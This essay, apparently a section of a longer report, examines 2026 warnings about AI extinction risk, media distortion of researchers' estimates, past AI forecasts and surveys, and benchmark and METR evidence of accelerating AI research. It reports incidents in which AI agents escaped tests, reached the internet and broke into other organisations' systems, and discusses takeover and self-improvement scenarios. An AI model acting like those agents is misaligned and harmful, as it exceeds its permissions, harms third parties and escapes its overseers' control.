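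The research document published with the letter had a section on superintelligence, and some of the people involved were very worried about it. Soon afterwards Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. Popular Science, whose article had accused other journalists of lying to their readers, added a note admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. Selman had spoken of "us", but the signatories were not all equally worried, and the article made some of them sound calmer than they were.

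### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a language model. In posts quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that "the people building AI" sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

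Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their makers intend. He replied that Coxon was correct, writing, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, he added in a follow-up that current models posed a low risk and that he worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

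Coxon described what other people believed could happen by about 2030, while Hubinger gave his own probability for the period to 2036. If Hubinger's 10% risk were spread evenly over those ten years, the risk by the end of 2030 would be about 4%. It would be lower if most of the danger came later, as one would expect if it depends on systems that don't exist yet. Attaching Hubinger's 10% to Coxon's date therefore more than doubles the risk.

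One of Coxon's two kinds of evidence was what he had heard at work, where colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time". Hubinger backed him up, as did Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising advanced AI and wrote that the company's more senior employees were generally more concerned. But Coxon had also written that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which is hard to reconcile with a statement about what "the people building AI" believe.

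The other kind of evidence was the attack in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attack shows that present agents can do serious things nobody asked them to do, and that a leading company failed to contain them. It doesn't show that AI could overcome everyone who tried to stop it. Coxon accepted on CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction" and said the worst current models could do was hack into things and damage infrastructure. He also told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, but he offered much less support for that date than for his account of the mood at Anthropic.

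Hubinger did not explain in his post how he had arrived at 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. This statement is better evidence than the percentage, because finding such a plan is his job. In its August risk assessment, by contrast, Anthropic found a low risk that automated research would lead to a catastrophe started by AI, but it was less confident of this than before and saw early signs of acceleration.

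The press repeated the number much more than the explanation. McGreevy's (2026) Fox Business article, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, reported Hubinger's opinion under a headline that attributes the chance to AI itself. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* put the figure before the speaker. People also easily overlook the ">" symbol. Most will remember "10%", although Hubinger set only a minimum and his words fit an estimate of 11% or 60%.

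CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* contains another slip. Strictly speaking, a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone is the chance that it will become able to. The chance that it actually does would be lower. Hubinger probably meant the chance that it does, and the headline combined his "could" with a number from a different sentence.

The British broadcaster LBC went a little further. The headline of its *They're gambling with our lives* (2026) turns the belief that Coxon attributed to AI developers into his own warning that AI could wipe out the human race by the end of the decade. The article also explains self-improving superintelligence as an agent's ability to find and fix faults in its own code. That is a far weaker ability, so readers who have seen AI correct a program might think superintelligence had almost arrived.

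None of these headlines included Hubinger's remark about current models, but some of the articles were careful. The Journal's *Researcher quits leading AI company over fears technology could 'kill us all'* and Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* both quoted the remark, and Financial Express also pointed out that Anthropic had not adopted his estimate. The BBC's opening, which Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reproduced, kept the words "he believes".

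Live interviews helped the audience less. On 9 September, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". According to *Prospect*, the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god", when it would have been more useful to ask Hinton why he thought so.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) makes the same complaint about CNN. When CNN's interviewer asked how extinction might happen, Coxon pointed to the July attack, and nobody asked whether he had any other evidence. Ball thinks both Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith, but he says Hubinger's figure "seems plucked out of thin air". He also cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames OpenAI for the attack. Its engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the agents a route to the internet, and she thinks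 they could have stopped the agents at any time if they had been watching.

Ball is right that the interviewers should have asked for reasons. Mitchell's account corrects the impression that the machines had become unstoppable, but it is not very reassuring, because an off switch is little use to people who don't know they need it. Carelessness is part of the danger if one of the world's leading AI companies wasn't watching its agents during a security test.

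In a passage quoted by Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, Marcus disagreed with Coxon about timing and thought he was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon, but found his account of the thinking inside the two companies "disconcerting (and plausible)". Talking Points Memo adds that people in AI give percentages for the chance of extinction without any framework for calculating them, and often know little about the fields in which they imagine the disaster would start.

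A defender can answer that a personal probability only summarises a judgement, and that "a serious risk" would be even harder to check, since some people would take it to mean 1% and others 50%. This is a good reason to give a number, but the number still needs an explanation. Other defenders pointed out that Coxon and Hubinger were not alone. According to CBS News, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July asking the American government to support ways to slow the automation of AI development. The letter is good evidence that the worry is widespread in the industry, although someone could sign it without expecting extinction.

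### "Science fiction"

The same changes can make a well-supported warning look remote. People can drop "current" from "Current models pose a low risk", report a range of estimates as zero, or replace what the speaker said with a scene from a film. The label "science fiction" is especially useful for this because it sounds like a judgement about evidence.

In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx agrees that the September warnings sound like the plot of a blockbuster. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, calls extinction by AI "a made-up risk" that people fear mainly because of films. Mounk's interview with him is titled *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, but in it Kaplan admits that he can't rule out extinction, and he compares its likelihood to that of aliens landing tomorrow.

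Films may well explain why people find the idea so easy to picture. Grba is right that science fiction can't serve as a forecast because it is drama written for entertainment, but for the same reason, a resemblance to science fiction doesn't refute a forecast. Kaplan's comparison with aliens is incomplete, because nobody has seen aliens on their way, whereas companies are openly trying to build superintelligence and their agents have already broken into other people's computers.

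The July attack shows how the label can mislead. A few years earlier, a story about AI agents escaping from a test and attacking another company would have sounded like a film. When it happened, the programmer Simon Willison called it "science fiction that happened". Shapira (2026) includes the phrase in his links in *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH*. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* describes three more cases, in which Anthropic's models reached the internet during tests and got into real computer systems without permission.

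In September, Financial Express wrote that Anthropic's controlled experiments did not show that today's AI systems could escape into the real world. This was true of the experiments, but the incidents in July had shown that they could. The otherwise careful article gave false reassurance, because a reader who relied on that sentence would have been less worried about rogue agents than the evidence warranted.

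Amodei's forecast that a swarm of agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months extrapolates from an attack that happened, and human criminals have used the same method, a network of hijacked computers, for decades. A critic could fairly argue that the date is too early, or that defenders would stop the swarm before it got far. But calling this forecast science fiction also ignores both facts.

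The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that those who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity that can be extended indefinitely, from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander replies that his argument requires only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He also accuses Pinker of having found further progress implausible at each stage since 2019. If that is fair, Pinker has repeatedly been wrong about the next step, but it doesn't follow that progress will continue as far as Alexander expects.

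Sceptics can also point to many predicted technological apocalypses that never came. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* traces popular fears of them back to the end of the First World War and suggests that demand for such fears far exceeds supply. It also argues that each prediction needs its own evaluation. Between the wars, for example, some writers warned that fleets of bombers would destroy whole cities and end civilisation. They were wrong about civilisation, but a town council that dismissed the entire warning would have built no air-raid shelters.

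## How past forecasts and reassurances turned out

People have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed. These misses don't show that the next date will also be too early, because until machines reach human level, every expired forecast counts as too early and nobody who predicted that they wouldn't get there can have been proved wrong. Until then, sceptics can be proved wrong only on smaller claims, such as how well an AI system will do on a mathematics test next year. The record therefore contains forecasts of large events that were too early and forecasts of small ones that were too late, and these errors are hard to compare.

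### Dates that have passed

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that "machines will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" that a man can do. His deadline passed in 1985. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. That meant 1978 at the latest, the same year Good had guessed. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

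A forecast can be right about an event but far too early. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, almost thirty years later than they had predicted.

Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. He wrote in his 1973 report that discoveries had not produced "the major impact that was then promised" in any part of the field. He largely blamed the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program must search grows so fast that methods which work on toy problems fail on real ones. British funding for AI fell sharply afterwards. Lighthill was right that the earlier promises had not been met. In a televised debate in 1973 he also called the general-purpose robot a mirage, but he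 gave no date, so his claim can't be disproved by a missed deadline, as Simon's was in 1985.

Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but that deadline passed in 2023 without any sign that they did. The period in which he expected the singularity itself runs until 2030.

In a book published in 1999, Kurzweil described the year 2009 in detail, predicting, for example, that people would produce most of their text by dictating to computers. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of these predictions and judged 127 of them, or 86%, correct or essentially correct. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used outside assessors, who put the share closer to half. Half is respectable for specific predictions made ten years ahead, but the gap between the two scores is a good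 reason to be careful with forecasters' assessments of their own predictions. Kurzweil's forecast that a computer will pass for human by 2029 will get a stricter test, because the rules of his bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor require two-hour interviews.

More recent experts have made the same mistake. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still compete to hire radiologists.

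Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists one failed prediction from each of 23 forecasters, all with deadlines that had passed by August 2026. Only one of the 23 was too pessimistic. Keenable's longer list has 44 claims by 30 people, including six by Elon Musk. Both lists leave out forecasts that came true, so they can't show how often forecasters are right. They also include only claims with deadlines, which sceptics seldom give.

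### Armstrong and Sotala's study

Armstrong and Sotala studied the record more systematically in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They used 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had collected from the literature. Armstrong and Sotala counted 95 of these as predictions of when AI would arrive and gave each a single date, a "median AI" estimate.

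Armstrong and Sotala found that experts' predictions contradicted one another badly and looked just like those of non-experts and those that had already failed. The most common forecast, among experts and non-experts alike, was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, and found no support for it.

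Researchers who studied forecasts of human-level AI had expected them to be poor on theoretical grounds. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, and become good at forecasting after a few thousand attempts. Someone who forecasts human-level AI gets no such feedback and may retire before the predicted date.

The study is limited because people who publish a date may have stronger views than those who don't, and because turning a vague passage into a single year requires judgement. It is good evidence that expertise had not helped people predict when AI would arrive. The resemblance to failed forecasts is only weak evidence that AI was far away, since someone who had said "twenty years" every year since 1956 would have been wrong for decades but would one day be right with the same forecast.

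### Two panels of experts

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, asked a group of leading researchers to consider AI's long-term future. The interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control. The group suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". Horvitz and Selman added that AI scientists openly called progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

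None of the events the panel doubted has clearly happened, so its scepticism hasn't been refuted. It would be hard to refute anyway, because the panel attached no number or date to "low likelihood". Its calm about the pace of progress has held up much less well. Bart Selman, who co-chaired the panel and later contributed to the 2015 open letter, recalled in the slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found warnings from outside the field "too alarmist". About five years later, many AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work.

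The panel had good reason in 2009 to doubt that a singularity was close, but much less reason to offer reassurance with no time limit. Its practical advice was better than its reassurance. It recommended research on checking the behaviour of complex systems and warned that future malware might use AI to learn about its victims.

AAAI convened another panel in 2024, under its president, Francesca Rossi. The panel's 24 members worked until spring 2025, covered 17 topics and surveyed other researchers, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). In the survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

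The question had no deadline, and "current approaches" is ambiguous. A language model that learns to reason through trial and error might count as a scaled-up version of the old approach or as a new one. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* narrowed the question to adding computing power and data to current models. Someone could agree with the 76% on either reading and still expect AGI soon from a new method.

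The panel's report (AAAI, 2025) attributes the field's caution to past over-promising, which led to several "winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed. Researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future, and philosophers such as Bostrom did so instead. The panel members who wrote about safety admit that even five years earlier, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of steering an AI system with plain English instructions, such as to answer as a wise and peaceful person would. Avoiding speculation kept researchers from repeating Simon's mistake, but it may also have made them slow to notice when progress sped up.

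Researchers closer to the work seem more worried. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people at leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviews don't contradict the AAAI survey, because the sample is small and a risk can be urgent without being likely.

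### Forecasts of test results

Forecasts of benchmark scores have dates and numbers, so sceptical forecasts can be checked. In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, and the actual figure was 50%. The forecasts were also too low for a test of general knowledge, but slightly too high for a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures.

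The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, contains newer forecasts. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest software tasks that an AI system could complete with 80% success took a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Both forecasts imply a doubling about every seven months, which is close to the average rate since 2019 but much slower than the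 recent pace. In another 2026 report, the institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

These forecasts were wrong about AI's performance on tests. A forecaster can expect AI to solve olympiad problems later than it does and still expect it to replace radiologists too soon, because a job includes much that no test measures.

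### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a story in which AI takes over programming in early 2027, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent around the end of that year. In one of its two endings the machines wipe out humanity, and in the other the developers slow down and keep control. *AI 2027* draws on trends, wargames, comments from experts and Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI.

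*AI 2027* published numerical forecasts alongside its story, and readers often confuse the two. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland said that any specific claim about an AI's goals was unlikely to be right. He recalled giving the goals in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

The title of *AI 2027* did not quite match the team's forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 in the title because it was still his most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". The most likely year can still be quite unlikely, since someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and no other year more than 15% thinks 2027 is the best guess but probably wrong.

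The authors then changed their forecasts several times.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 in the story, 2028 as Kokotajlo's median |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) |

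The rows aren't strictly comparable because their milestones differ. A "superhuman AI researcher" here means roughly a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI.

The December 2025 dates come from a new model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than before, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (Isshiki) (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, instead attributed the delay to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which follows a Guardian article, reported that the expert had changed his mind and given humanity more time. It also quoted Gary Marcus, who had dismissed the original scenario as a work of fiction.

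In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025 and found that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in the story. If that pace had continued, the full automation of coding would have slipped by about a year, from early 2027 to early 2028. But the 65% averages very different measures, and a critic at Second Thoughts pointed out that it mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. Lifland and Kokotajlo's own figure for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, was only 17% of what they had predicted. A co-author replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast.

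The critic had the stronger argument. An intelligence explosion depends on uplift, and a company can build data centres on schedule without getting any closer to one. The forecasters deserve credit for publishing the 17% figure, but they also chose which predictions to grade and how to combine the grades.

Other forecasters became more cautious in the same period. After OpenAI released GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025) argued that full automation of AI research before 2028 would now probably require a large breakthrough. Greenblatt had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was plausible, and he lowered his odds when it did not happen.

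The evidence that reversed this trend came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After an eleven-week investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) adds that human researchers still controlled the work, and that METR ruled out faster growth in training hardware as the cause. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

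Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. This grade is better than February's in that it starts from someone else's measurement.

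The size of the speed-up from AI is still uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, on a multiplicative scale, the speed-up is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 with METR's low figure and 2.4 with its high figure. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. If METR's low figure is correct, the speed-up falls within that range and the forecast does not need revising.

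The forecasters' simpler methods, most of which extend recent trends, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They admit that they wrote quickly and have not worked out why their earlier model was wrong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. He also thinks that anyone who changed their mind dramatically in November had ignored months of earlier evidence. If he is right, the swing in published dates partly reflects how forecasters follow the news.

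### What the surveys asked

Surveys avoid relying on a few outspoken people, but the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. The largest, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, covered 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Grace and colleagues (2024) published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The table compares this survey with the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026.

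| Survey | What has to happen | Condition | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues undisrupted | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Science continues undisrupted | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
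| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | The same | 2047 |

The forecasts in the first two rows come from the same survey but are 69 years apart. This gap makes little sense, because a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the later date by saying that the question about occupations also requires economic deployment. But AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both questions. A likelier explanation is that "every task" makes people think of tests and puzzles, while "every occupation" makes them think of surgeons, plumbers and nursery teachers. The 2016 survey had the same problem.

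The answers also change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier. ChatGPT's release between the surveys gave researchers some reason to revise their forecasts, but hardly enough to justify a 48-year change.

The last two rows are conditional. The institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the date of 2050 applies only if they do. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance must reach 50% later than that.

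The institute often asks panellists to predict what the panel itself will say in the future, which has caused confusion before. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel, one of the institute's reports gave a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the average expert had actually predicted that 23% of panellists would say rapid progress best described the state of AI in 2030. The institute corrected the report after a reader complained. The two figures can differ widely, since someone certain that progress will be slow might still expect a quarter of her fellow panellists to call it rapid.

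AI Impacts also asked its respondents for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% among the 1,321 researchers who answered this version of the question. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. A headline could therefore accurately give the result as either "one in twenty" or "one in six". The question has no deadline, and it also covers permanent disempowerment, which people could survive.

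The same paper reports that the audience at a public Harvard event, asked a similar question beforehand, gave a mean answer of 50.5%. They had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, the organisers had added wording about development continuing "unimpeded", and more than two years had passed since the AI Impacts survey. The difference shows how much a percentage depends on who answers. A forecaster's accuracy on other questions is little help in choosing between 5% and 50%, because nobody can build up a record of correct forecasts of human extinction.

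### Using a record of mistakes

Forecasting errors in both directions are mainly a reason to widen the range around a date. A forecaster who is ten years too early about robots and three years too late about mathematics tests hasn't shown that her next date will be right on average. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 in the summer of 2026 to 2027 by November. Anyone who quotes either year should allow for at least another change of that size, in either direction.

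The reasons for past mistakes are more useful than their number, because readers can check a new forecast for the same assumptions. Simon and Minsky had seen programs prove theorems and solve puzzles, and assumed that the rest of intelligence would be about as easy. The forecasters who underestimated MATH assumed that progress would continue at roughly its old rate. The November forecast could repeat Simon and Minsky's mistake, since it predicts that AI will acquire "research taste", the judgement to choose good experiments, soon after learning to write code. The experts who expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 risked the same mistake as the MATH forecasters.

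The failures alone don't justify a probability near zero. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, using only the number of failed attempts. If each of the 70 years from the first AI workshop in 1956 to 2026 counts as a failed attempt, the rule gives human-level AI a chance of 10/81, or about 12%, in the next ten years, and 2/73, or about 3%, in the next two. The estimate leaves out everything else known about AI, including that computers are faster than they were in 1956. Raising 3% to 50% requires evidence that is about 35 times as likely if human-level AI arrives within two years as if it doesn't. Past forecasts can't provide that evidence, so it has to come from what present systems can do.

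## What stage AI has reached

In mid-November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led an index that combines the results of many AI tests, with a score of 65. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that it had just overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The same article mentions an OpenAI model that found 81 previously unknown, serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and a Google system whose robots sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz lines with 96% success. These results are impressive, but they don't show whether, or by how much, AI is speeding up its own development, which is what the argument for a near singularity depends on.

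Under the test in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a system brings a "recursive gain" if it helps produce a successor that can make the next comparable improvement with less work. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from each system to the next. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the fact that AI does a growing share of the research does not by itself show that this is happening. Most of the available figures measure AI's share of the work or its test scores, so they are only indirect evidence of whether such gains are continuing.

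### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures how long a task an AI system can complete, based on the time a skilled human would need. The horizon depends on how reliable the system has to be, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for 50% and 80% reliability. METR expects a system with a 50% horizon of two hours to succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, though the system itself may need only ten minutes.

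METR uses more than a hundred software tasks. It times skilled people on them and runs each AI system about eight times on each task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. It then fits a curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

In this formula, t is the time a person needs, p is the system's chance of success, and a and b are constants that METR estimates for each system. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which b·log t equals a, which makes p 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter because a system is more reliable on short tasks.

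*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 and other leading systems of the time at around 110 minutes, and found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, although a correction in March lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

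Then the best systems became too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and could say only that its time horizon was "at least" 16 hours. In May, it called any reading above 16 hours unreliable. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that the longest task takes a person about 30 hours. To estimate the task length at which a system's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the system usually fails. If only a handful are hard enough, one lucky success can move the estimate by many hours. The time horizon was the best evidence that progress had sped up since 2024, but it can't establish whether progress sped up again after the spring of 2026.

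### The capabilities index

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has a higher ceiling than a single test because it combines many. Epoch estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that took different tests and add harder tests when models master the old ones. The size of a point is arbitrary. GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 167.

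Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose 17 points in the thirteen months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 a year, which is fast but hardly faster than before. However, Epoch can score only models it has access to, and companies use their strongest models for their own research months before releasing them.

### Code and research work

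Outsiders depend mostly on the companies to learn what those models do. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. Claude's share would also be 80% if the programmers wrote as much as ever and Claude added four lines for each of theirs, so the figure doesn't show that Claude took over four-fifths of their work. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the constraint, which is an example of Amdahl's law.

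In September Anthropic published a broader measure, its R&D Automation Index. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from below 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude carried the work forward while people supervised it. Anthropic rated none of the work as fully autonomous (EconoTimes, *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*). It used its own models to make the ratings.

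The rise within six months is striking, but it doesn't translate into an equal speed-up. If the 26% is a share of the researchers' time and Claude does that part instantly, the other 74% still takes as long as before, so the work as a whole goes only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude's help with work that people lead would add to this, but the index doesn't measure how much.

Employees' estimates are far higher. In a document that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls in October, users of the best internal model said it made them around twelve times as productive, double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers the polls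 very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may not have become any better at judging their own speed.

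### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. This is the best evidence so far, because it comes from outsiders with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) describes how they worked. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

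The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 if METR includes the models of all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would mean 1.9 exaggerates the change, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make 1.4 the less reliable figure.

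METR could also include models that Anthropic had trained since July but not released. Zvi points out that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. This helps explain why Epoch's index looks steady while Anthropic's data show an acceleration.

METR names several weaknesses in its measurement. The tests consist of tasks whose results are easy to check, so progress on other work may be slower. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Although METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI, it thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

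Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In August it acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research substantially, but less than twofold, and in September it still reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the August statement with a private version of the same report, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup just below twofold. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speedup above twofold plausible. The table lists these figures alongside those in Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models.

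| Date (2026) | Where the figure comes from | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's report, public version | Below 2 |
| August | The same report, private version | Just below 2 |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| By early November | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
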